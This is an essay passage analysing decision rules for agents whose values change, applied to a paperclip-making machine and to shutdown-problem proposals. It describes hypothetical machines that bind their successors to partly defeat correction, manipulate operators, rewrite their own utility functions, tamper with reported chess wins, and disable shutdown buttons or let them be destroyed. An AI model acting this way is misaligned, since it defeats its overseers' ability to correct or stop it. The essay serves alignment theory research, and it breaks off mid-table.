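People could avoid exploitation by giving every self a permanent weight. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to make all the weights equal, but he objects to equal weights for two reasons. First, people would feel alienated from their decisions if selves fifty years away counted as much as the self who is choosing. Second, equal weights can favour adapting to an oppressive society over reforming it. Suppose a person's past, present and future selves assign utilities of 2, 2 and 6 to a life in which she comes to accept the oppression, and 3 each to a life in which she reduces it through activism. The averages are about 3.3 and 3, so equal weights imply that she ought to adapt.

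He therefore argues that being exploitable isn't irrational. It is irrational to choose an option that is certain to be worse than another, but having preferences that could lead to that choice is not the same as making it. I have no reason to expect the two ticket offers, and no other preferences would serve me better for every set of offers I might receive. If I had preferred *In the Heights* all day, I would have saved some money. But if my friend had offered a choice only in the morning, I would have picked the show that was worse by my actual morning preferences.

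Philosophers use a similar argument about betting to show that credences, or degrees of belief, should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet, will accept a pair of bets that loses money however tall Andi is. Pettigrew thinks the mere possibility of such bets is as weak a reason here as it is in the case of preferences, but he accepts a stronger argument based on work by Mark Schervish. Suppose we judge how well credences guide someone by the average payoff they lead to over all the bets that person might face. Then for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that do better in every possible world.

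This calculation needs a fixed utility function to measure the payoffs, and an agent whose preferences change doesn't have one. Some choices are better by the agent's morning preferences and others by its afternoon preferences. Calling the two sets of preferences inconsistent with each other only restates that they differ, and doesn't settle whether the change is irrational.

I find this persuasive about people. It would be odd to say that Aneri mustn't change her mind about autonomy because somebody might then charge her for it twice. She may still have reason to plan for the change. For example, if I know in the morning that by the afternoon I will want to see *In the Heights*, I would be foolish to buy a ticket to *Hamilton*.

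The argument is weaker for a designed machine. Anyone who knows how the machine sets its weights can work out which offers will exploit it, then repeat them with every machine of the same design. Suppose a broker sells the paperclip machine a contract committing it to the mixed plan, in exchange for 40 paperclips it has already made. At equal weights, the machine gains 25 utils from the plan and gives up only 20 in paperclips. After the switch, the broker offers to cancel the contract for 10 staples, and the machine accepts because cancelling lets it make 20 more staples. It ends up with 460 paperclips and 490 staples instead of 500 of each.

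The operators can also judge the result from a fixed standpoint. If they want staples, they can compare ways of setting the weights by the average number of staples each produces over the offers they expect the machine to receive. Pettigrew thinks a person whose values change can't make this kind of comparison. Exploitability can therefore be a fault in a machine's design even if he is right that it isn't irrational.

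### Caring about what later selves care about

The averaging rule applies its weights to local utility functions, which leave out what each self thinks of the other selves' values. Applying the weights to a later self's overall utilities instead can produce reversals, even when the weights look consistent. One might want to do this because if I care about tomorrow's self, and she cares about the self of the day after, it seems natural to take her concern into account too.

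Let u_k be the utility that the self k days from now gets on that day, and let W_k be its total utility, which includes its concern for later selves. Suppose each self values its own momentary utility fully and gives weight aδ^k to the total utility of the self k days later, where a and δ are positive numbers:

W_0 = u_0 + aδW_1 + aδ²W_2 + …

To find how much the present self values each day's momentary utility, we replace every W on the right-hand side with its own formula. The resulting weights, w_k, are

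w_0 = 1

w_1 = aδ

w_k = δ(1 + a) × w_{k−1}, for k of 2 or more

So from the first day onwards, w_k equals (a/(1 + a)) × (δ(1 + a))^k. If a is 1 and δ is 0.45, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on. The weight falls by 55% on the first day of delay and by 10% on each day after that.

An agent can choose between 10 utils tomorrow and 12 the day after. Today they are worth 4.5 and 4.86, so the agent plans to wait for the 12. Tomorrow they will be worth 10 and 5.4, so it will take the 10.

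The reversal happens because the present self counts the second day twice. It gives that day a weight of 0.45², or 0.2025, through direct concern for that day's self, and another 0.2025 through concern for tomorrow's self, who also cares about the second day. No choice of a can prevent this, because the first day of delay multiplies the weight by aδ and each later day multiplies it by δ(1 + a), which is always larger.

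If we apply the same numbers to momentary utilities, the weights are 1, 0.45 and 0.2025, and no reversal occurs. The agent would also be consistent if each self cared directly about the total utility of only the next self. With a weight of b on that total, the weights on momentary utility would be 1, b, b² and so on.

If a machine's successors are also averaging machines, each has a local utility function, such as 10 utils per staple, and an aggregate one that it uses to make decisions. If the designers averaged the aggregate functions, they would count distant goals more than once. Goldstein's example avoids this problem because it has only one future period, so the last self has no successors to average over.

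### Binding the successor

A machine that foresees its own reversal won't buy the broker's contract, because its successor will pay to cancel it. It would prefer a contract that nobody can cancel. With equal weights, it would give up almost 50 paperclips to bind its successor to the mixed plan, since the plan is worth 25 utils more to it than making only staples, and each paperclip is worth half a util.

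People bind their later selves too. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of Pyotr, a young Russian count who is due to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He has seen too many young socialists lose their ideals, so he signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies, and arranges that only his wife can revoke it. Many readers will sympathise with Pyotr because they think his present values are better than the ones he fears he will acquire.

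The operators of the paperclip machine have the opposite view of its values and want it to stop making paperclips. The machine lets them change its goal, but first makes sure that its successor will keep making some paperclips. The operators get 480 staples and 250 paperclips instead of the 500 staples they could have had. The machine meets Goldstein's definition of corrigibility because it let them install the new utility function, but the correction only partly worked.

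Giving the present self more weight makes this worse. The machine prefers to bind its successor whenever the present self's weight is above 4/9. At 8/9, the weight that made it indifferent to the 10-util staple goal, it would give up as many as 225 paperclips to do so. If it can bind its successor without giving up any paperclips, it is also no longer indifferent to the switch, because switching is worth 8/9 × 750 + 1/9 × 4800 = 1200 and keeping the paperclip goal is worth 1000. It then has a reason to manipulate its operators into offering the switch.

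Goldstein's effort penalty helps if binding the successor takes a lot of work. The machine would then judge that plan by the paperclip function alone, which gives the plan at most 750, while accepting the staple goal is worth 2750 at equal weights. But the penalty has no effect if the machine can bind its successor with a line of code. Hudson's transformed machine doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates its actions as if its goal would stay the same and so places no value on a contract that restricts a staple-making successor.

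An averaging machine has a reason to protect its aggregate function from both its operators and its own successor, just as a fixed-utility agent protects its goal. Before the switch, the machine would most prefer a successor that has the staple function as its local utility function but still decides by the average.

### Three ways to evaluate self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent that can modify itself will want to do so. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent can make any modification at any time, but nobody else can modify it.

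They compared three ways to calculate the value of an action. In the formulas below, h is the history up to and including the present step, E is an expected value, V is the value of the future, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps.

- Hedonistic: E[u_next(h) + γV(current policy)]. The agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step.
- Ignorant: E[u_now(h) + γV(current policy)]. The agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
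- Realistic: E[u_now(h) + γV(next policy)]. The agent scores the future by its present utility function, and takes into account how a modification would change its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each. The first is about hedonistic agents. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, so a hedonistic agent can get the highest possible value by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. In their example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. The agent makes every outcome worth 1 and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy this, and could be hard to stop.

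An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, because it doesn't expect a modification to affect what it does later. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

The third theorem shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by its original utility function. A realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone, because it can predict that the modified player would win fewer games. This holds only in situations the agent actually reaches. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

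| | Which function scores the future? | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The present one | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The present one | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prefer realistic agents but acknowledge that such agents will resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong utility function. A similar problem arises if a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want. The agent would want to stop learning so that it kept acting on its present function.

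The averaging machine falls between the hedonistic agent and the realistic one. It predicts how a new goal will change its behaviour, as a realistic agent does, but also counts the new goal's own scores in favour of adopting it, as a hedonistic agent does. If the present self has all the weight, the machine is a realistic agent, and it behaves more like a hedonistic one as that weight decreases.

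We can work out how much weight it needs to resist the chess player's bug. Suppose its present function gives v to carrying on as normal and w to what would happen after it made everything worth 1. If the present self has weight α, the modification is worth αw + (1 − α), and carrying on is worth v. The machine modifies itself if

α < (1 − v)/(1 − w)

If w is 0 and the machine expects to win 90% of its games, it will modify itself only if the present weight is below 0.1. If it expects to win only 20%, it will modify itself if the present weight is below 0.8. An averaging machine therefore has the most reason to abandon its goal when it expects to do badly at it.

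The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply directly to this machine, because it requires a utility function that doesn't depend on modifications, and the aggregate function depends on which goals the machine has. But one step of the proof still works. An agent that can choose how its successor will make decisions won't choose a method it expects to do worse by its present standard if a better one would take the same resources. For the averaging machine, that standard is the aggregate function, which is why the machine tries to preserve its weights.

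### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Many people who worry about powerful AI expect it to protect its goals, whatever they are, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They claim that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before it drops the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

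In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic simplified the paper's example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something necessary for it. According to the paper, depriving yourself of a means you will need later is normally irrational, but not when that means is the goal itself.

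I think the critic is right about Marian as the example describes her. She wants the wall to be blue, and it won't be. The paper's answer would work if she wanted never to fail at a goal she still had, but that is a different and stranger goal. Southan gave a similar answer about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and refuses cake on Tuesday. Southan said that she fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal", because she no longer has the goal when she refuses.

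The argument is more plausible if Marian changes her mind before she decides about the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view on which someone who has an end, but doesn't intend a means she thinks necessary, can become coherent again by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing that the means is necessary. (A common objection is that these responses aren't equally rational.) On the wide-scope view, Marian can give up wanting a blue wall on the first day and then ignore the button without being incoherent. But this doesn't give her a reason to change her mind while she still wants the wall to be blue.

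Other commenters suspected that the argument applied only to short-sighted agents, or that it repeated the theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan rejected both readings. He said the paper doesn't predict that machines will change their goals, and he agreed that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He also found it plausible that machines will protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

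A fixed-utility machine will keep its goal whether or not rationality required anyone to build it that way, so the paper's conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses a decision-theoretic analysis to conclude that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even when those desires are chosen at random.

If the paper is right, though, designers can build machines that give up their goals without being irrational. One commenter compared two formulas. If a machine adds up how well every future moment satisfies its present values, it will protect those values. If it scores each moment by the values it will have then, it will want values that are very easy to satisfy. An averaging machine combines the two formulas and can have both problems. The commenter thought nobody had found a satisfying formula for a machine that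 doesn't care whether its goals change. That is a little too pessimistic, given what Armstrong and Holtman proved about their indifferent machines.

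## Selves that may never exist

Pettigrew's rule counts a self only in the states that contain it. Other rules also count selves that might have existed but don't, or selves in a course of events that the agent knows didn't happen.

### Keeping options open

Suppose someone must book a restaurant now for a dinner several months away. One restaurant serves only fish, another serves only steak, and a third serves both. If she knew what she would want on the night, she would value the third exactly as much as the better of the other two. If she strictly prefers the third to each of the others, the natural explanation is that she doesn't know what she will want.

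Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this explanation into a theorem. His agent first chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. If she always likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu it contains, and meets some other weak conditions, she ranks menus as if by the formula

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

The sum runs over possible later selves s, and the maximum is over the options b on menu x. U(b, s) is the utility that self s assigns to option b. So each possible self picks its favourite option, and the agent adds up the utilities of those picks. The utilities for the dinner might be these.

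| | Later self who wants fish | Later self who wants steak |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 4 | 1 |
| Steak | 1 | 3 |

The fish restaurant is worth 4 + 1 = 5, the steak restaurant is worth 1 + 3 = 4, and the restaurant with both is worth 4 + 3 = 7.

If the two later selves are equally likely, halving these totals gives the expected aggregate utility when the later self has all the weight in each state. Kreps's agent therefore behaves like an averaging agent whose present self has no weight. But her choice of restaurant doesn't affect what she will want, whereas the paperclip machine's choice determines which later self exists.

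The selves in the formula are also only a way to describe her choices, and several different sets of selves may fit those choices equally well. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) give the example of an agent who ranks menus drawn from three options only by how many options each menu contains. We can represent her with selves 1 to 3 below or with selves 4 to 6.

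| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Self 5 | Self 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Option b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the first three selves, and 3, 5 and 6 with the last three. The ranking is the same, but each of the first three selves is indifferent between two of the options, while none of the last three is indifferent between any two.

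Their solution is to put lotteries on the menus. For example, a coin toss between a and b can be added to a menu that contains option a and a coin toss between b and c. With selves 1 to 3, the menu is worth 5 before and after the addition. With selves 4 to 6, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because self 5 prefers the new lottery to everything else on the menu. Whether the agent prefers the longer menu therefore shows which set fits her. Dekel and colleagues proved that the set is essentially unique if every later self ranks lotteries by expected utility. The main condition for such a set to exist is that being able to randomise among the items on a menu makes the agent neither better nor worse off.

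They also dropped Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse, which lets some later selves have negative weight. Pyotr, the young count who arranges to give away his land before he loses his ideals, prefers a shorter menu. Suppose his later self may be either still an idealist, who assigns 4 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it, or a conservative, who assigns 0 and 3. If the idealist has a weight of 1 and the conservative has a weight of −1, a menu that only allows giving the land away is worth 4. A menu that also allows keeping it is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so Pyotr signs the document. Pettigrew's rule has no negative weights, so it can explain why an agent binds a later self whose values are outweighed, but not why the agent would count that self's satisfaction as bad in itself.

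Without lotteries, we can't tell from an agent's ranking of menus which selves it wants to bind. Dekel and colleagues construct a ranking that fits two different lists of selves, and one self that appears on both must have positive weight on the first list and negative weight on the second. With lotteries, the sign of each self's weight is unique.

Doubling a later self's utilities affects the choice of menu in the same way as doubling its probability, so choices between menus can't determine the sizes of the weights or put two selves on a common scale. Ahn and Sarver add the choices people later make from the menus. If the possible selves we infer from someone's choice of menu match how often she later picks each option, we can identify both the probability of each self and the relative size of its utilities. They also describe what happens when someone completely overlooks a taste she will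 turn out to have. Their method suits repeated choices such as dinner, but it is much less help to Aneri, who will choose between police work and conservation only once.

Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, found that this kind of additive representation still exists when both of Kreps's substantive conditions are relaxed. Because so many rankings of menus have such a representation, finding one is weak evidence that the agent thinks about its later selves at all.

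### Adding and multiplying over every possible self

If the paperclip machine instead gave equal weight to both possible later goals in every state, keeping the paperclip goal would be worth (1000 + 0)/2 = 500. Switching at s utils per staple would be worth (500 + 500s)/2, so the machine would accept any rate above 1 util per staple. The rate had to be above 3 when the machine didn't count the absent staple-maker.

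With n paperclips, m staples and a rate of 10 utils per staple, the machine's utility is n/2 + 5m whichever goal it has. The machine now cares about its goal only as a way to get more items, and it would make staples without waiting for anyone to ask. Counting every possible self in every state has made it a fixed-utility agent again, with a function that values both items.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, also counts every self on a fixed list, but multiplies instead of adding. In his geometric rationality, an agent first works out the expected utility E_i of a lottery for each self i, with utilities that can't be negative. It then ranks lotteries by the product

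E₁^p₁ × E₂^p₂ × …

where the exponents are the selves' weights and sum to one. This is closely related to a solution that John Nash gave for bargaining between two people. As A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, explains, Nash proved that maximising the product of the two parties' utilities is the only method with four properties:

- Changing the scale of either party's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
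- Neither party could do better without the other doing worse.
- Adding options that the parties reject doesn't change the outcome.
- It doesn't matter which party we call the first.

Suppose two selves with equal weight want opposite things. We can give either of them everything it wants, or toss a fair coin.

| | First self | Second self | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
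| Option B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An averaging agent is indifferent between A, B and a fair coin toss between them. The geometric agent is also indifferent between A and B, but strictly prefers the coin toss to either. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that if A and B are equally good, mixing each half and half with A gives equally good results. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives the coin toss, so the agent should be indifferent between A and the coin toss.

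The violation occurs because the agent takes the expectation of each self's utility before multiplying. If it multiplied the selves' utilities within each outcome and then took the expectation, the coin toss would have value 0, like the options it mixes, and all the axioms would hold.

Goldstein is therefore right that geometric rationality departs from the axioms while his own proposal doesn't, at least for the aggregate function without recalculated weights. His explanation, that the departure comes from random sampling, is imprecise. An averaging agent can also toss a coin when two options tie, but it can't prefer the toss to both options. His reply also omits the other difference between the approaches, which is that Garrabrant's selves count in outcomes where they don't exist. A rule could count selves this way without ever preferring a toss to both options, or the reverse.

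Multiplying the utilities removes one fault of Goldstein's machine, its sensitivity to sweetening, because multiplying the staple function by any positive number leaves the ranking the same. With paperclips and staples, keeping the goal gives a product of 1000 × 0 = 0. Switching gives 500 × 5000 at 10 utils per staple and 500 × 500 at 1 util per staple, both more than 0. The zero of each scale still matters, though. If we add 1000 to every score the staple function assigns, then at 1 util per staple keeping the goal gives 1000 × 1000 and switching gives 500 × 1500, so the machine refuses to switch.

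A longer list of selves causes worse trouble. Suppose the operators might also have wanted thumbtacks, and the machine could make 500 of those instead. Any goal it adopts for certain then leaves at least one self on the list with nothing, so the product is 0: a paperclip-maker makes no staples or thumbtacks, a staple-maker makes no thumbtacks, and a thumbtack-maker makes no staples. The best lottery is a coin toss between staples and thumbtacks, so the machine would rather toss the coin even if the operators ask for staples.

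Garrabrant defends giving up the independence axiom on grounds of fairness. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 20 |

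If only the first two cities are available, the couple choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 16, over Atlanta, where it is 12. Now suppose there is an 80% chance of the California job. If they plan to go to Atlanta if it falls through, Alice's expected utility is 2.8 and Bob's is 16.4, for a product of about 46. If they plan to go to Boston, Alice's is 2 and Bob's is 17.6, for a product of about 35. They plan on Atlanta because Bob already does well from the chance of California.

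If the job falls through, an outsider hoping to exploit the change might offer to sell Garrabrant's couple a move to Boston. They refuse and stick to the plan they thought fair in advance, so they pay nothing. Critics of the example have two good replies. First, Bob could do better by going to Boston and compensating Alice, though Garrabrant assumes compensation is impossible. Second, the couple's choices would satisfy the axioms if their joint utility for Atlanta could depend on whether Bob had had his chance at the job. The second reply seems more reasonable here than it did for the machine's recalculated weights, because the couple care about fairness.

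Either way, Bob accepts Atlanta because of a California life that he now knows he won't have.

### Choosing as if the coin hadn't landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* isolates this kind of reasoning. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

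Once you know the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4950

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. These are the probabilities of someone who has heard the rules but not the result, as *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains.

An updateful agent revises its probabilities as it learns and picks the action that is best under the revised ones, so it refuses to pay Omega the $100. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities and follows it whatever happens, so it pays. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if such offers from Omega were a regular part of life. The page also gives Nesov's opposing thought that someone who cares about winning shouldn't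 hand over $100 for nothing.

A symmetric version of the problem makes a stronger case for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while someone who always refuses gains nothing. This shows that ignoring the other branch can leave an agent worse off in every branch. It doesn't prove that paying is rational in the original problem, where someone who pays on tails loses money.

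Pettigrew's rule is updateful because it uses the agent's present credences. Once the machine learns that the coin landed tails, the heads state has probability zero and the selves in it drop out of the calculation. An updateless machine would keep counting them. It would also have no reason to abandon a policy halfway through, which partly explains its appeal to people who want machines to stay predictable as they change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when updateless agents keep their properties over time.

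So far, the person on heads and the person on tails both want money. Suppose instead that the machine gets the paperclip goal on heads and the staple goal on tails. On tails, Omega asks for 100 staples. On heads, Omega gives the machine 10,000 paperclips if it predicts that the staple-maker would have paid. If each item is worth 1 util, the policy of paying is still worth 4950 utils, as in the earlier sum. If each staple is worth 1000 utils, the policy is worth 5000 − 50,000 = −45,000 utils, and the machine shouldn't pay. Whether it should pay therefore depends again on the common scale.

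Bargaining avoids the need for a common utility scale, but only if both sides can gain. In the original problem, the staple-maker only loses from the policy and the paperclip-maker only gains, so the staple-maker would never agree to it. In the symmetric version, each gives up 100 of its own items and receives 10,000 of them, so both would agree to the policy before the toss, however their utilities were scaled.

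### Bargaining between possible values

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski combined updateless decision theory (UDT) with this kind of bargaining. He started from a conflict between never updating and learning what people want. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, which Demski last edited in May 2026, an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn".

Suppose a machine thinks that humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. A policy of making whatever humans turn out to want is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth 50, and always making puppies is worth 45. So an updateless machine sensibly chooses to make whatever humans turn out to want.

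But people who value puppies might also care about puppies in other worlds, including worlds where people wanted rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If both possible sets of values are nosy and count every world equally, the sums change as follows:

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
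| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans want | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine now makes rainbows everywhere, even after it learns that humans want puppies.

Demski's proposal treats each hypothesis about human values as a party to a negotiation. If the parties reach no agreement, the machine does what an updateful agent would do. For each alternative policy, it calculates how much each hypothesis gains over this fallback, then picks the policy with the largest product of gains. Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90.

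In this example, however, the parties have nothing to trade. Every extra puppy means fewer rainbows, so no policy gives both more than the fallback, and the largest possible product is 0. The perverse policy in the last row also has a product of 0, so the rule ranks giving humans what they want and giving them the opposite equally. This tie arises only because the values are perfectly nosy. If each hypothesis gives slightly more weight to its own world, the perverse policy is worse for both and the rule excludes it.

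Trade can produce odd results. Suppose the world where humans want puppies can produce rainbows worth 300 instead of 100, and the world where they want rainbows can produce puppies worth 300. If the machine makes the opposite of what humans want in each world, both hypotheses get 300, compared with 90 and 100 under the fallback. The product of the gains is 210 × 200, the highest available. People who wanted puppies would then get rainbows, in exchange for puppies made by a machine in another world that may not exist.

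One commenter objected that if people really don't mind which world gets the puppies, the machine should just make rainbows, since they take fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if "half rainbows, half puppies" described what people want, but that if it describes their uncertainty about what they want, always making rainbows is a disaster for people who turn out to want puppies. Demski's answer is reasonable, but the protection is weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees only what the puppy hypothesis values across all worlds, not what people see in their own world.

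Demski also acknowledges that if two hypotheses are exact opposites, anything that helps one hurts the other. The product of gains can then never rise above 0, so the machine has no reason to pursue improvements that would benefit every other hypothesis. Machine learning could easily produce a set in which every hypothesis has an opposite, so that no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests that the machine might need to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values.

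Demski says that his rule, unlike Garrabrant's, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He argues that a policy that can't be improved for one party without harming another always maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. He calls these a fair prior, to distinguish them from the machine's actual probabilities. This holds for any single choice of policy. But the fair prior depends on which policies are available, just as recalculated weights depend on the offer, so a machine that applied the rule afresh to each new problem would have no single utility function across them. Demski's machine avoids this problem because it chooses its policy only once.

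### Sub-agents that disagree about the button

Bargaining could be applied to the shutdown problem by giving one part of the machine a utility for making paperclips and another a utility for shutting down when someone presses the button. A.H. tried this with Nash's product, arranging the utilities so that the product is 0 if the machine ignores a press. The machine then shuts down when told to, but it still has the usual incentives to interfere with the button. Suppose the product is 0.8 if nobody presses the button and 0.4 if somebody does, and each is equally likely. The expected product is then 0.6. Even if disabling the button reduced the 0.8 to 0.7, the machine would still do better by disabling it.

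A.H. multiplies the utilities within each outcome and then takes the expectation, so his machine, unlike Garrabrant's agent, maximises expected utility. He suspects that this causes the problem. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved more generally that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

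John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) gives the two sub-agents different assumptions about the button as well as different goals. The machine acts, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the machine acts again. Each sub-agent can veto any action, in which case the machine takes a default action. They maximise, respectively,

E[u₁ | do(button unpressed)] and E[u₂ | do(button pressed)]

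where u₁ is the utility function for the ordinary task and u₂ is the one for shutting down. The notation "do" comes from causal modelling. The task sub-agent plans as if something outside the world will hold the button up, whatever anyone does, and the shutdown sub-agent plans as if something will push it down.

Wentworth and Lorell expect three results. First, the sub-agents will bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. Each is certain of winning, so each promises the other full control if it loses. Once the button has or hasn't been pressed, the machine pursues only the matching goal. Second, the machine's first action must be at least as good as the default for both sub-agents. The shutdown sub-agent would veto building a new machine that made paperclips forever, because it expects to want that machine to stop. Third, neither sub-agent will try to influence the button,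 because each believes that nothing can influence it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this last result, since the machine might acquire a reason to interfere through bets with outside agents that hold ordinary beliefs.

When A.H. described his failed attempt, Wentworth replied that it mainly lacked these different assumptions. The assumptions also prevent a trade that could spoil other designs. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that never shifts the overall balance between two kinds of outcome, but still manipulates the button to get better outcomes of one kind. For example, it might arrange to be shut down when paperclips are scarce and keep running when they are plentiful, leaving the overall chance of shutdown the same. Sub-agents that think they can't affect the button have no reason to make this trade.

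For a button that people can press at any time, the proposal adds a sub-agent for each time the first press could come and one for the case where it never comes. Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend this to other instructions, with one sub-agent for each sequence of instructions the machine might receive. Every successor the operators could ask for would then have a veto from the start, although most would never take control. One commenter thought this would make the method unusable for anything beyond shutdown, because the number of sub-agents grows exponentially and a single veto can stop the machine.

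Other objections apply to the simple version too:

- The machine loses bets. Both sub-agents treat the button as independent of the person who presses it, so a better-informed agent could win money from them. Wentworth suggested adding a sub-agent with accurate beliefs that cares only about winning such bets, but didn't know whether it would give the machine a reason to interfere with the button.
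- The machine may refuse to invest. Suppose an action costs 1 util now and gains 10 at every later step. The shutdown sub-agent is sure there will be no later steps, so it may see only the cost. Wentworth replied that this depends on u₂, which needn't value the task at all.
- The default action is hard to choose. If the machine does nothing by default, and the shutdown sub-agent likes that best, it will veto everything else.
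- A veto is also a threat. Either sub-agent could demand a larger share of control and block every action until it got one, so it is unclear how designers could give one of them more bargaining power.
- Nothing protects the button. The shutdown sub-agent expects a press even if the button no longer exists, so it has no reason to veto removing it. Wentworth confirmed this, and the proposal says openly that the machine wouldn't try to keep the button, or the people who might press it, in working order.

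The last point matters most for correcting the machine. The machine has no incentive to destroy the button, but it may do so by accident while making paperclips, and both sub-agents would be indifferent to the loss.

In the comments, Wentworth also criticized Holtman's rival design, which he had looked at for about an hour. He argued that before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent plans as if it will pursue its first goal forever, so it should prefer to build successors that ignore the button. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulations, in which the agent had that option and didn't take it, and offered to test any counterexample. Wentworth proposed a choice between two machines for making petrol cars, only one of which would switch to electric cars after a press. He and the defender still disagreed about what the agent would do.

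Another commenter argued that Wentworth and Lorell's combined machine must violate the independence axiom, since both sub-agents would rather gamble on the button than accept either result for certain. Wentworth didn't think this followed, because the sub-agents would negotiate over many things besides the gamble, and a concession elsewhere might balance it. He expected the pair to behave like some kind of expected-utility maximiser, but one whose probability of a press mostly reflected the sub-agents' relative bargaining power. The machine would have no reason to change that probability when the operators walked towards the button, even though it would look like a belief about what they will do.

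## Does the agent's boundary have to include humans?

The reader who commented on Goldstein's draft suspected that describing his machine as an ordinary utility maximiser might mean counting humans as part of it. The suspicion is natural because the operators supply the machine's later goals. If other people type in an agent's utility function, the machine and those people together may seem to be the real decision-maker.

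In a model of an agent, the agent's boundary separates what the agent chooses from its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) formalizes this boundary with a Cartesian frame, which consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each act in each state. We can write the frame as a table with a row for every act and a column for every state. The agent picks the row, and everything outside the agent determines the column. The environment can include other agents and their acts, so people may appear in the columns.

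### The operators outside the machine

Suppose the operators may replace the paperclip goal with the 10-util staple goal. The machine can carry on working or lobby them to make the switch. Lobbying leaves it with 50 fewer paperclips but raises the chance of a switch from 0.1 to 0.9.

We want columns whose probabilities don't depend on what the machine does, so each column should describe how the operators would respond to each of the two acts.

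| | Never agree | Always agree | Agree only if lobbied | Agree only if not lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
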